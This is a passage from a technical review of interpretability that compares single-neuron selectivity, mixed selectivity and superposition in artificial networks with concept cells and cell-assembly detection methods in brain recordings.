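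For the second step, Klindt and colleagues turn to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If K of N variables are active, recovery is possible with high probability when the number of dimensions M satisfies

```
M > C · K · log(N/K)
```

for some constant C. For the Gemma autoencoder, K · log(N/K) is about 162, far below the 2,304 dimensions available. This is much more encouraging than the coherence theorem, but it applies to suitably random directions, and the directions in a trained network need not resemble random ones. It also assumes that one knows the directions, when in practice the autoencoder has to learn them. Moreover, the simple encoder of a sparse autoencoder cannot recover the codes optimally even where better methods could. Some features may have no such code in the first place, because the quantity they represent varies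 along a curve.

The third step assumes that true variables are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. There is some evidence that sparse codes are easier to interpret than dense ones. In work that Klindt and colleagues review, people saw groups of words, each defined by one dimension of a word embedding, and had to spot the word that didn't belong. They were right 57% of the time for the original dimensions and 71% for sparse ones. But such judgments depend on context. Given "apple", "orange" and "android", a person thinking of fruit removes "android" and a person thinking of technology removes "orange". A high score therefore means that people can find a pattern in a feature, and they might also find one in a feature from a convenient but arbitrary decomposition.

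## Recordings of single units: selective and mixed responses

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to record from it alone, vary the input, and note what makes it respond. Researchers who do this in brains and artificial networks find some *selective* units, which respond to very few inputs, and many units whose responses are harder to describe.

### Grandmother cells and concept cells

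A *grandmother cell* is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces the name to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, a Philip Roth character obsessed with his mother. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but not who cooked them. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. The theory allows many copies of a grandmother cell, so losing one or two need not erase the memory of the grandmother, but each copy must represent only her.

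The best-known candidates for selective units come from people with epilepsy. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a second session soon afterwards, the researchers showed more pictures of whatever had produced a response.

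The researchers recorded 993 units in the second sessions, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were signals from several neurons that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average a responsive unit reacted to only 2.8% of the pictures. In 51 of the responsive units, the response was also invariant, meaning that different pictures of the same thing set it off. One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*. The 51 units are about 5% of the total, but this share isn't an estimate of how common concept cells are, because the researchers had chosen pictures they already knew would trigger responses.

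It is also unclear whether these cells respond to a person or to a kind of face. Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found cells that respond to groups of faces with similar visual features, whoever the faces belong to. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend to lack information about sensory features. A visual code can hardly explain the Halle Berry cell, which also responded to her written name. But only eight of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 experiment responded to both a person and that person's name, so there may well be cells of both kinds.

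### How many things a concept cell responds to

Science writers quickly connected these neurons with grandmother cells, as *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later case, a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also noted how quickly they had found pictures that made the cells fire. If each cell responded to only one thing, finding that thing within a half-hour session would take extraordinary luck.

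Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one. If an experimenter records 42 cells and shows 88 pictures, the expected number of cells that respond is 42 × 88/20,000, or about 0.18, which is one cell every five or six sessions. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) reports 7.9 responsive units per session, more than forty times as many, in sessions that averaged this size. The experimenters chose pictures that would be familiar to the patients, which improves the odds of a response, but probably not by that much.

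Waydo and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate the fraction of things that a cell responds to, which they call its sparseness, `a`. They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions. They first assumed that every value of `a` was equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to work out which values best explained each session. The average estimate was 0.54%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell responds to 50 to 150 of them.

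A cell like this usually looks far more selective than it is. The probability that it responds to at least one of `S` pictures is

```
1 − (1 − a)^S
```

which is 38% for `a` = 0.0054 and `S` = 88. Among the cells that do respond, about 78% respond to exactly one picture. An experimenter would therefore see an apparent "Jennifer Aniston cell" in most cases, even though the cell had a hundred or so other triggers.

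The estimate has two weaknesses. It assumes that these cells identify objects. If they instead track things the patient has recently seen, a cell might respond to just one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things in that memory system. It also assumes that every cell is equally sparse, which would give an average of 15.9 responsive units per session, twice the number observed.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that a model in which all cells shared one sparseness fitted data from a later experiment extremely badly. A model with two groups of cells fitted much better. In the hippocampus, 7% of cells responded to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% responded to only 0.1%. With a hundred pictures, the smaller group would produce about two-thirds of all responses, so experimenters get a distorted view of the typical cell. But even a cell that responds to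 only 0.1% of stimuli would respond to 20 things out of 20,000. The two-group model fitted less well in other regions, and testing one cell directly would take thousands of pictures.

Some researchers still defend the single cell as the unit. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, calls a representation localist if one can interpret a unit's activity without knowing what the other units are doing. Roy finds such units throughout the brain and argues that there is no evidence for distributed representation, which Roy takes to require dense activity.

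Cells with a hundred triggers do not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. If one fires, it narrows 20,000 possibilities to about 108. If a second cell with an unrelated set of triggers also fires, fewer than one wrong possibility remains on average. Each cell is very informative, but identifying the person takes a combination. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* accordingly treats concept cells as members of small assemblies. Recording one cell at a time cannot show whether the members fire together.

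### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex are rarely as selective as concept cells. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that the single neuron is the right thing to study, and one of their examples is an experiment by Rigotti and colleagues (2013). The data came from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks of trials, it then had to recognise the same sequence, and in others it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the right order. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks.

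Many neurons responded to combinations of object, position and task. For example, one fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to object A or D in second place, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

Rigotti and colleagues then tested whether the population carried information that was missing from individual neurons' average responses. For the type of task, they added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average was the same in both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. This kept every neuron and removed only the average difference between tasks, although Hu and colleagues describe it as excluding the selective neurons. A decoder could still identify the task from the population at better than chance. Its accuracy rose with the number of neurons and with how much the monkey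 had to remember. The same was true for the identity of each object.

Suppose a neuron fires for a cup in the recognition task and for a key in the recall task. If cups and keys are equally common, its average rate is the same in both tasks, so it would appear indifferent to the task in a standard analysis. But if other neurons' activity indicates that the monkey is remembering a cup, we can tell which task it is doing from whether this neuron fires. Rigotti and colleagues combined neurons from different recording sessions, so their result concerns how the neurons' responses complement one another, not whether the neurons fire together.

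They also estimated the *dimensionality* of the activity, the smallest number of axes needed to specify the patterns for all 24 conditions. A linear decoder can separate more of the 2²⁴ possible two-way groupings of the conditions when the patterns have more dimensions, so they based the estimate on the number of groupings it could separate. While the monkeys remembered both objects, the estimate approached the maximum of 24 as the number of neurons grew. To get enough neurons, they had to create extra ones by relabelling the objects in real recordings. Simulated neurons that each encoded a single variable gave fewer than eight dimensions.

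In the recall task, the dimensionality of the neural responses fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. A decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. When Rigotti and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's mixed response, correct and error trials no longer differed in dimensionality. When they subtracted the linear part instead, the difference remained. This links nonlinear mixing to success in the task, but it is only a correlation, since something else, such as distraction, might both disturb the responses and cause the mistake.

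### Nonlinear mixing and superposition

A small example shows why nonlinear mixing is useful. Let `x1` be 1 for a cup and 0 for a key, and let `x2` be 1 for recall and 0 for recognition. Suppose a downstream neuron has to fire when exactly one of these is 1, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). This reader is linear: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. If it receives one neuron for each variable, it needs weights that satisfy

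```
key, recognition:    0         ≤  θ
cup, recognition:    w1        >  θ
key, recall:         w2        >  θ
cup, recall:         w1 + w2   ≤  θ
```

Adding the second and third lines gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w1 + w2 exceeds θ, which contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Adding a third neuron whose activity is `x1 + x2` doesn't help, even though that neuron has mixed selectivity, because the reader could already compute the sum. If the third neuron instead fires only for a cup in the recall task, its activity is `x1·x2`, and the reader can solve the problem with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5.

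| Condition | x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | Reader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup, recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key, recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup, recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two neurons, the four activity patterns lie in a plane. The third neuron lifts one of them out of that plane, so the patterns span three dimensions. A linear reader can then implement all 16 ways of sorting the four conditions into two groups, up from 14.

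Superposition also produces neurons that respond to several things, but for a different reason. In the earlier example of three features that share a plane, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum:

```
neuron 1 = f1 − 0.5·f2 − 0.5·f3
neuron 2 = 0.87·f2 − 0.87·f3
```

This mixing is linear and uses one fewer dimension, but it causes interference. In the XOR example, the network uses an extra dimension to make a computation possible.

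An experimenter may need to present two variables together to tell whether a neuron mixes them linearly or nonlinearly. A neuron that mixes linearly responds to the pair with the sum of its responses to each variable alone, all measured from baseline, while the response of a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity differs from that sum. This test is harder to interpret for an MLP neuron, because its ReLU can make the response nonlinear even when its input is a sum of the variables' separate contributions.

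The two kinds of overlap also call for different remedies. If features overlap to save space, a sparse autoencoder with more features than there are neurons is a sensible way to separate them. In the XOR example, that method could mislead. The pattern for a cup in recall is (1, 1, 1). A dictionary with one feature per neuron rebuilds it from three active features, at an L1 penalty of 3. A dictionary with a dedicated feature for this pattern needs only that feature, at a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. Training therefore favours features for "cup in recognition", "key in recall" and "cup in recall". None of these is simply "cup", although the population already has a cup neuron. A better way to understand such a population would be to vary the object and the task in every combination and work out what a reader could compute from the responses.

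The terminology can hide this difference. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) use "mixed selectivity" for neurons that represent several unrelated features, and propose superposition as the explanation. They grouped activation vectors from an early layer of an image classifier into clusters and took a direction from each cluster. The five images that most strongly activated a direction tended to resemble one another more than the top five images for a neuron did. They found much the same in recordings from brains' visual systems, and suggest that brains may use superposition too. But the similarity of the top images doesn't show what happens when features occur together, so it is only indirect evidence that the mixing is linear.

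### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Removing a unit may barely affect a network's performance even if the unit's responses are easy to name. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit responds much more to one class of image than to the others, then ablated units and measured the loss in performance. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and loss in performance was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated.

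A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), objected to the use of overall accuracy. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on a single class by 40 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 points. The reply measured each class separately and found that removing one unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicted reasonably well which units mattered to a class.

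Ablation is also limited because it removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore tested whether networks need to learn selective units at all, by penalizing class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks could largely do without selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. These findings are compatible with the reply, since a trained network can depend on selective units that it would not have developed under different training.

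### Neurons shared across models

If a neuron reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training, other networks may develop one like it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in language models with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two models of similar size. Because models split text into tokens differently, they aligned the activations at the token boundaries both models shared. They correlated every MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. They call these mutual nearest neighbours Rosetta neurons.

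Across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the number of shared neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, N, as

```
R = c · N^α,   with α between about 0.5 and 0.7
```

where `c` is a constant for each comparison. An α of 0.6 means that a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. Vision models with between 80 million and 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

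In a smaller comparison, Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. At 14 million parameters, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) had a match, compared with 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) at 410 million. All the models in this comparison were trained on the same amount of text, so longer training does not explain the lower percentage in the larger models.

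A matching rule can pair neurons by chance, especially when there are millions of them. Before training, the same pairs of Pythia models had between 51 and 143 matches, with no steady growth. Untrained models of other families and untrained vision models also had few matches and no trend. As another control, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one trained model's activations, so that the two models' responses no longer belonged to the same input. Roughly 20 to 100 matches remained. Chance therefore explains very little of the result. However, the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can count as shared even if their responses are only weakly correlated.

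The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and took the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores, which is high when a neuron strongly favours or suppresses a few tokens. The average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed a single coherent feature. As models grew, the proportion of neurons judged coherent rose among shared neurons and fell among the others. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are proxies, but on both, the gap between shared and other neurons widened with scale.

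Their explanation starts from superposition. Features compete for a limited amount of clean space in individual neurons, and the network divides that space to get the most benefit:

```
maximise   Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r)
subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,   with w_r proportional to r^(−β)
```

The features are ranked by importance, and `w_r` is the importance of the feature with rank `r`. The score `s_r` measures how far that feature dominates its best neuron. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, and the total budget `κN` grows with the number of neurons. In the best solution, features up to some rank r₀ get

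```
s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1
```

and features beyond r₀ get no clean space. The budget makes r₀ grow as N^(1/β), so the number of features clean enough to match across models grows at that rate too. The features already near the top of the ranking become cleaner still, which would produce the widening gap. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 2 and 1.4. But the model assumes both superposition and the steady decline in importance, and β comes from no separate measurement, so the exponent itself is weak evidence for the explanation. The widening gap is a better test.

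Larger Pythia models also had more shared neurons for specialised material such as code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues took one that responded to JavaScript from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used its activation alone to select JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. The F1 score, which penalises both missed functions and wrong choices, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron in the same model also responded to JavaScript but had no match in other models, and it scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The comparison covers only one chosen neuron of each kind, but it shows that a single MLP neuron can be a very good detector, even in a model where most neurons have no counterpart elsewhere.

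### What a selective response establishes

The evidence for the JavaScript neuron is unusually strong because the researchers could check it against a whole labelled collection. Nobody can test a patient's neuron against every person the patient knows. Interpretability researchers often limit themselves in a similar way by looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of 10 million tokens, it responds to 50,000 of them, and the top 20 examples are 0.04% of those. The same caution applies to the "entity cells" that researchers have reported in language models.

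A unit that detects a feature perfectly may be only one of many that carry it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language-model unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing that unit's output barely changed the next-token predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The model used the distinction but had spread it over many units, so no particular one was necessary. Testing only the unit would have wrongly suggested that the distinction was unimportant.

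A network can have separable parts even if its individual neurons are not selective. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks and compared two of the tasks. When the neurons used softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, 74% of them specialised in one task. With tanh, whose output can be negative, no set of neurons served one task without the other, and an index of how well ablation separated the tasks was 0. Ablating directions instead of neurons raised the index to as much as 0.47. The difference between softplus and tanh fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that preventing negative activity favours representing different variables in different neurons.

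Selectivity can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose groups of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, by how selectively they responded to a task's pattern, then ablated them. Across twelve combinations of task and model, some groups were the main cause of the model's success, some were a minor cause, some only accompanied it, some interfered with it, and some had no effect. No two combinations shared the same main cause with an effect of similar size.

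## Finding cell assemblies in brain recordings

To look for Hebb's assemblies, researchers have to record many neurons at once. Electrode arrays can pick up the *spikes*, or brief electrical discharges, of a hundred or more neurons. Calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent indicator that glows in active cells, can follow hundreds or thousands. Both methods produce a table with one row per neuron and one column per moment. Researchers don't know in advance how many assemblies the table contains, how large they are, or how closely their members' spikes should coincide, so each detection method has to make assumptions about some of these.

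### Correlated groups

A standard approach treats an assembly as a group of neurons whose spike counts rise and fall together. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, start with these steps:

1. Divide the recording into short time bins, often 15 to 30 milliseconds long, and count each neuron's spikes in each bin.
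2. Subtract each neuron's average count and divide by its standard deviation (z-scoring), so that busy neurons do not dominate.
3. Compute the correlation between every pair of neurons and arrange the results in a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, or *principal components*. Each is a set of weights, one per neuron, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of the neurons' activity.
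5. Keep the components whose eigenvalues are too large to have come from independent neurons.

If the neurons were independent and the recording endless, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite recording, chance correlations push some above 1 and others below. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about random matrices, gives the upper limit for n independent neurons and B bins:

```
λ_max = (1 + √(n/B))²
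```

Shin, Satchell and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical*–hippocampal reactivation patterns, still use this bound. For 100 neurons and 10,000 bins, it is 1.21. An assembly of k neurons with a correlation of ρ between each pair has a true eigenvalue ℓ of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The measured eigenvalue tends to be higher, because the component also absorbs chance correlations. As long as ℓ exceeds 1 + √(n/B), it is about

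```
λ ≈ ℓ · (1 + (n/B)/(ℓ − 1))
```

An assembly with a smaller ℓ than that disappears into the noise. For ten cells among the 100, this gives:

| Correlation between members | True eigenvalue | Measured eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.48 | Found |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.25 | Usually found |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | No higher than noise | Usually missed |

Recording for four times as long lowers the bound to 1.10, and the weakest assembly then exceeds it, at about 1.12. Adding 300 uninvolved neurons to the original recording raises the bound to 1.44 and hides the assembly whose correlation is 0.02. Recording more neurons therefore helps only if they include more of the assembly's members.

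Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues tested the bound on simulated recordings of 40 neurons over 8,000 bins, with up to ten assemblies of four cells. Each assembly was active in 0.5% of the bins. The number of eigenvalues above the bound matched the number of assemblies when active members fired at least five times as fast as usual. At lower rates, the method found too few assemblies. The researchers also recorded 14 neurons in a rat's hippocampus and 42 in its somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, for about two minutes while it explored new objects. They found three assemblies, two of which had members in both regions.

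### Why the components blend assemblies

A component that passes the bound may mix several assemblies. For example, two separate assemblies, A and B, might each have ten cells and a correlation of 0.05 between members. Both patterns then have an eigenvalue of 1.45, and so does any mixture of them, such as (A + B)/√2 or (A − B)/√2. Principal component analysis (PCA) therefore can't distinguish the original patterns from their mixtures, and chance differences in the recording determine which mixture it returns. The same ambiguity under rotation affects Gaussian sources.

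Principal component analysis also has trouble separating assemblies that share cells, because principal components must be perpendicular and the patterns of overlapping assemblies are not. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated two five-cell assemblies that shared two cells, and the components mixed the assemblies' activity. If two such assemblies are equally strong, the first component is roughly their sum and gives the shared cells the largest weights. The second is roughly their difference and gives those cells weights near zero, so anyone using it to identify an assembly's members would miss the shared cells.

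The 2011 method avoids this problem by clustering neurons within the space that the significant components span. More recent versions, such as the one in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, use independent component analysis (ICA) instead. PCA determines how many components to keep, and ICA then separates the assemblies. ICA can do this because the activity of an assembly that is usually quiet and occasionally very active is strongly non-Gaussian.

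ICA can also separate assemblies that share cells. It first rescales the retained components to have equal variance, and in the rescaled space the patterns of independently active assemblies are perpendicular even if they overlap. ICA may merge two assemblies if one regularly sets off the other within the same bin, as Hebb's theory allows, because their activity is then not independent.

### From weights to members

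ICA gives every neuron a weight in every assembly, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to decide which neurons are members. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) describes a rule that accepts neurons whose absolute weight is at least two standard deviations above the average for that assembly. *Disrupted-in-schizophrenia-1 is required for normal pyramidal cell–interneuron communication and assembly dynamics* sets the cut-off at twice the standard deviation, without adding the average. *Adaptive communication* uses Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best divides the absolute weights into two groups.

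These choices can matter a great deal. If 25 of 100 neurons have equal weights and the rest have none, each member's weight is 0.20. The first rule sets the cut-off at 0.22, so no neurons qualify, while the second sets it at 0.17, so all 25 do. When members have equal weights, the first rule excludes any assembly that includes a fifth or more of the recorded neurons.

A cut-off also tends to exclude cells that belong to several assemblies, because a cell that fires for many reasons correlates less with any one assembly. For example, a recording of 100 cells might contain assemblies of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between members of the same assembly that belong to no other. If weights are proportional to each cell's correlation with the assembly's activity, a cell in six equally strong assemblies has a weight of about 0.21 in each, compared with 0.33 for the other members. Its weights are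 all below the first rule's cut-off of 0.22, so it appears to belong to no assembly. The rule could therefore miss concept cells if they have a hundred or so triggers, as Waydo and colleagues estimated.

Other methods have the opposite fault. *Neuronal Assemblies Evidence Distributed Interactions within a Tactile Discrimination Task in Rats* points out that several clustering algorithms put every neuron in an assembly, although many recorded cells probably belong to none.

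### Counting recurring patterns

*Frequent item set mining* uses a stricter definition, which requires all of an assembly's members to spike in the same time bin several times. Computer scientists developed the technique to find products that customers often buy together. Applied to brain recordings, it treats each time bin as a shopping basket and the neurons that spike in it as the products. *Finding neural assemblies with frequent item set mining* (Picado-Muiño, Borgelt and colleagues, 2013) used it to search for sets of any size. The search is fast because adding a neuron to a set can never increase the number of bins in which the whole set spikes. If two neurons spike together only once, the algorithm can skip every larger set that contains both.

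The harder problem is deciding which patterns are not due to chance. Picado-Muiño and colleagues simulated 100 independent neurons that fired 20 times a second, over 1,000 bins of 3 milliseconds. Each neuron fires in about 6% of the bins, so the probability that four particular neurons all fire in a given bin is about 0.06⁴, or 0.000013. The chance that they do so at least three times in the recording is roughly one in three million. But 100 neurons form 3,921,225 sets of four, so we should expect about one such pattern by chance, and the simulations contained slightly more than one on average.

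Picado-Muiño and colleagues found that testing each set separately either let through many false patterns or, with stricter rules, rejected real ones. They therefore tested *signatures*, meaning the size of a pattern and the number of times it occurs, which requires far fewer tests. They made *surrogate* recordings, copies of the data altered to remove the coordination between neurons, and rejected every pattern whose signature also appeared in a surrogate. If a recording has 30 signatures to test and the target overall error rate is 1%, each signature can have an error rate of at most 1 in 3,000, so 3,000 surrogates are enough.

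In one demonstration, they hid an assembly among 100 neurons. Its seven neurons fired together seven times. Their method returned the assembly and ten related sets, including one with an extra neuron that had joined in by chance four times. *Accretion*, a method from 1978 that builds up groups one neuron at a time, returned 66 sets. Only seven were related to the assembly, and none was the assembly itself. Across 64,000 simulated recordings with hidden assemblies of various sizes, the new method reported only five unrelated patterns in total. However, it missed many small or rarely active assemblies because their signatures also occur by chance.

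Requiring every member to fire at once does not fit Hebb's theory, in which different cells may fire on different occasions. If each of an assembly's seven members independently takes part in 80% of its activations, all seven fire together in only 21% of them (0.8⁷). In the rest, the method detects various smaller sets of cells.

### What a surrogate preserves

How researchers make surrogates determines what they count as an assembly. In a *circular shift*, they move each neuron's whole spike train in time by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps each neuron's rhythm and bursts but removes all coordination between neurons, including slow changes in firing rate that they share. A group of neurons that merely becomes more active whenever the animal runs can therefore look significant.

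*Jittering* moves each spike by a small random amount. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of neurons in dCA1 and medial orbitofrontal cortex against 1,000 surrogates, in which each of one neuron's spikes moved by up to 25 milliseconds. Jittering preserves changes in firing rate over seconds, so only more precise coordination can pass the test. A group of neurons could easily pass a circular-shift test and fail a jitter test. Whether the circular-shift result is then a false positive depends on the timescale one thinks an assembly should have.

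### Pairwise models of joint activity

Researchers have also tested how much of a population's activity follows from pairs alone. A *maximum-entropy model* reproduces chosen measurements and otherwise has as little structure as possible. If the measurements are each neuron's firing rate and the correlation between each pair, the probability of a pattern σ is

```
P(σ) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ_i h_i σ_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij σ_i σ_j )
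```

Here `σ_i` is 1 if neuron i spikes in a bin and 0 if not, `h_i` adjusts how often it spikes, and `Z` makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive coupling `J_ij` makes neurons i and j more likely to spike together. This is the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, but the model has only 10 + 45 = 55 parameters.

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) applied such models to the retina in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. Pairs of cells were weakly correlated, but groups of ten or more showed strongly collective behaviour, which the pairwise model described quantitatively. They found similar results in networks of cultured cortical neurons. Weak correlations can have large effects because there are so many pairs. If the neurons have equal firing rates and each pair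 has a correlation of 0.05, the variance in the number of active cells is 45% higher than for independent neurons in a group of ten, and almost six times as high in a group of 100.

This result means that one cannot dismiss a group just because its pairs look nearly independent. However, pairwise correlations do not always reveal a group's structure. Suppose two neurons fire independently, each in half the time bins, and a third fires in every bin where exactly one of them does and in no others. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a pairwise model treats all eight firing patterns as equally likely, although four of them never occur. PCA would also find nothing, because it starts from the same correlations.

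Pairwise models also become less reliable in larger populations. In *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009) concluded that success with small groups will usually not carry over to systems of realistic size. *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) confirmed that the models perform excellently for groups of fewer than 20 neurons in the cortex. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) modelled up to 120 retinal neurons. Pairwise couplings were not enough for groups of 40 or more, so they had to add a term for how many cells fire at once.

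*Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that, with firing rates and correlations typical of the cortex, these models eventually predict a second state in which up to 90% of the neurons are active for long periods. Recordings show no such state. A model can therefore match the correlation between every pair of neurons and still be badly wrong about the whole population. Even a good fit gives only a set of couplings, so a researcher who wants a list of assemblies has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

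### Assemblies at several timescales

The methods described so far fix one bin width and look for spikes in the same bin. Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, let both the timescale and the order of firing vary. For each bin width, their algorithm takes every pair of neurons, A and B, and counts how often B spikes a given number of bins after A, trying several delays. If A spikes in 200 of 10,000 bins and B in 300, chance alone gives about six such coincidences at any one delay. The algorithm picks the delay with the most coincidences and tests whether there are more than expected by chance.

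The test subtracts the count for the same delay in the opposite direction. Say neuron B follows neuron A by two bins 30 times and precedes it by two bins 12 times. A temporary rise in both neurons' activity would raise both counts, so the algorithm tests the difference of 18. For spikes in the same bin, it subtracts the count at a delay of two bins. The subtraction removes the effect of slow changes in activity without surrogate data, but it also hides pairs in which each neuron follows the other equally often at the same delay.

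The algorithm then treats each significant pair as a single unit that is active whenever the pair's pattern occurs. It tests this unit with each remaining neuron, adds the neurons that pass, and repeats until no more pass. *Phasic dopamine reinforces distinct striatal stimulus encoding in the olfactory tubercle* uses a later version that keeps only the most significant timescale for each pair.

In simulations with 50 neurons, the method recovered five kinds of assembly, from millisecond synchrony to broad increases in firing rate. Its performance declined markedly only when assembly patterns contributed less than about 4% of spikes, or when more than about 30% of spikes were attributed to the wrong neuron. It wrongly assigned about 0.5% of neurons.

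Russo and Durstewitz then analysed recordings from rats. Assemblies in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, mostly had a precision of 15 to 50 milliseconds. In the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to monitor behaviour, the precision was mainly 120 to 700 milliseconds. In the hippocampal region CA1, it was about 30 to 1,500 milliseconds, but assemblies slower than 100 milliseconds appeared only when the rats had to alternate between two choices after a delay, not when they explored freely. Some neurons in CA1 assemblies preferred different places from the assembly as a whole. The recordings came from several earlier experiments, so differences among regions may partly reflect differences between experiments. Even so, an analysis that uses only 25-millisecond bins could easily miss many of the assemblies in the cingulate cortex.

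### Comparisons of detection methods

Nobody knows the true assemblies in a brain, so researchers compare methods on simulated data. Mölter and colleagues tested eight algorithms on simulated calcium recordings, usually with 469 neurons and ten assemblies of about 16 cells. Four performed well under a wide range of conditions. One clusters moments with similar activity instead of correlated neurons, two combine PCA with ICA, and the fourth combines PCA with Promax, another way of rotating the components. Item set mining and a version of Promax that uses the Marchenko–Pastur bound found too many assemblies, especially with more neurons.

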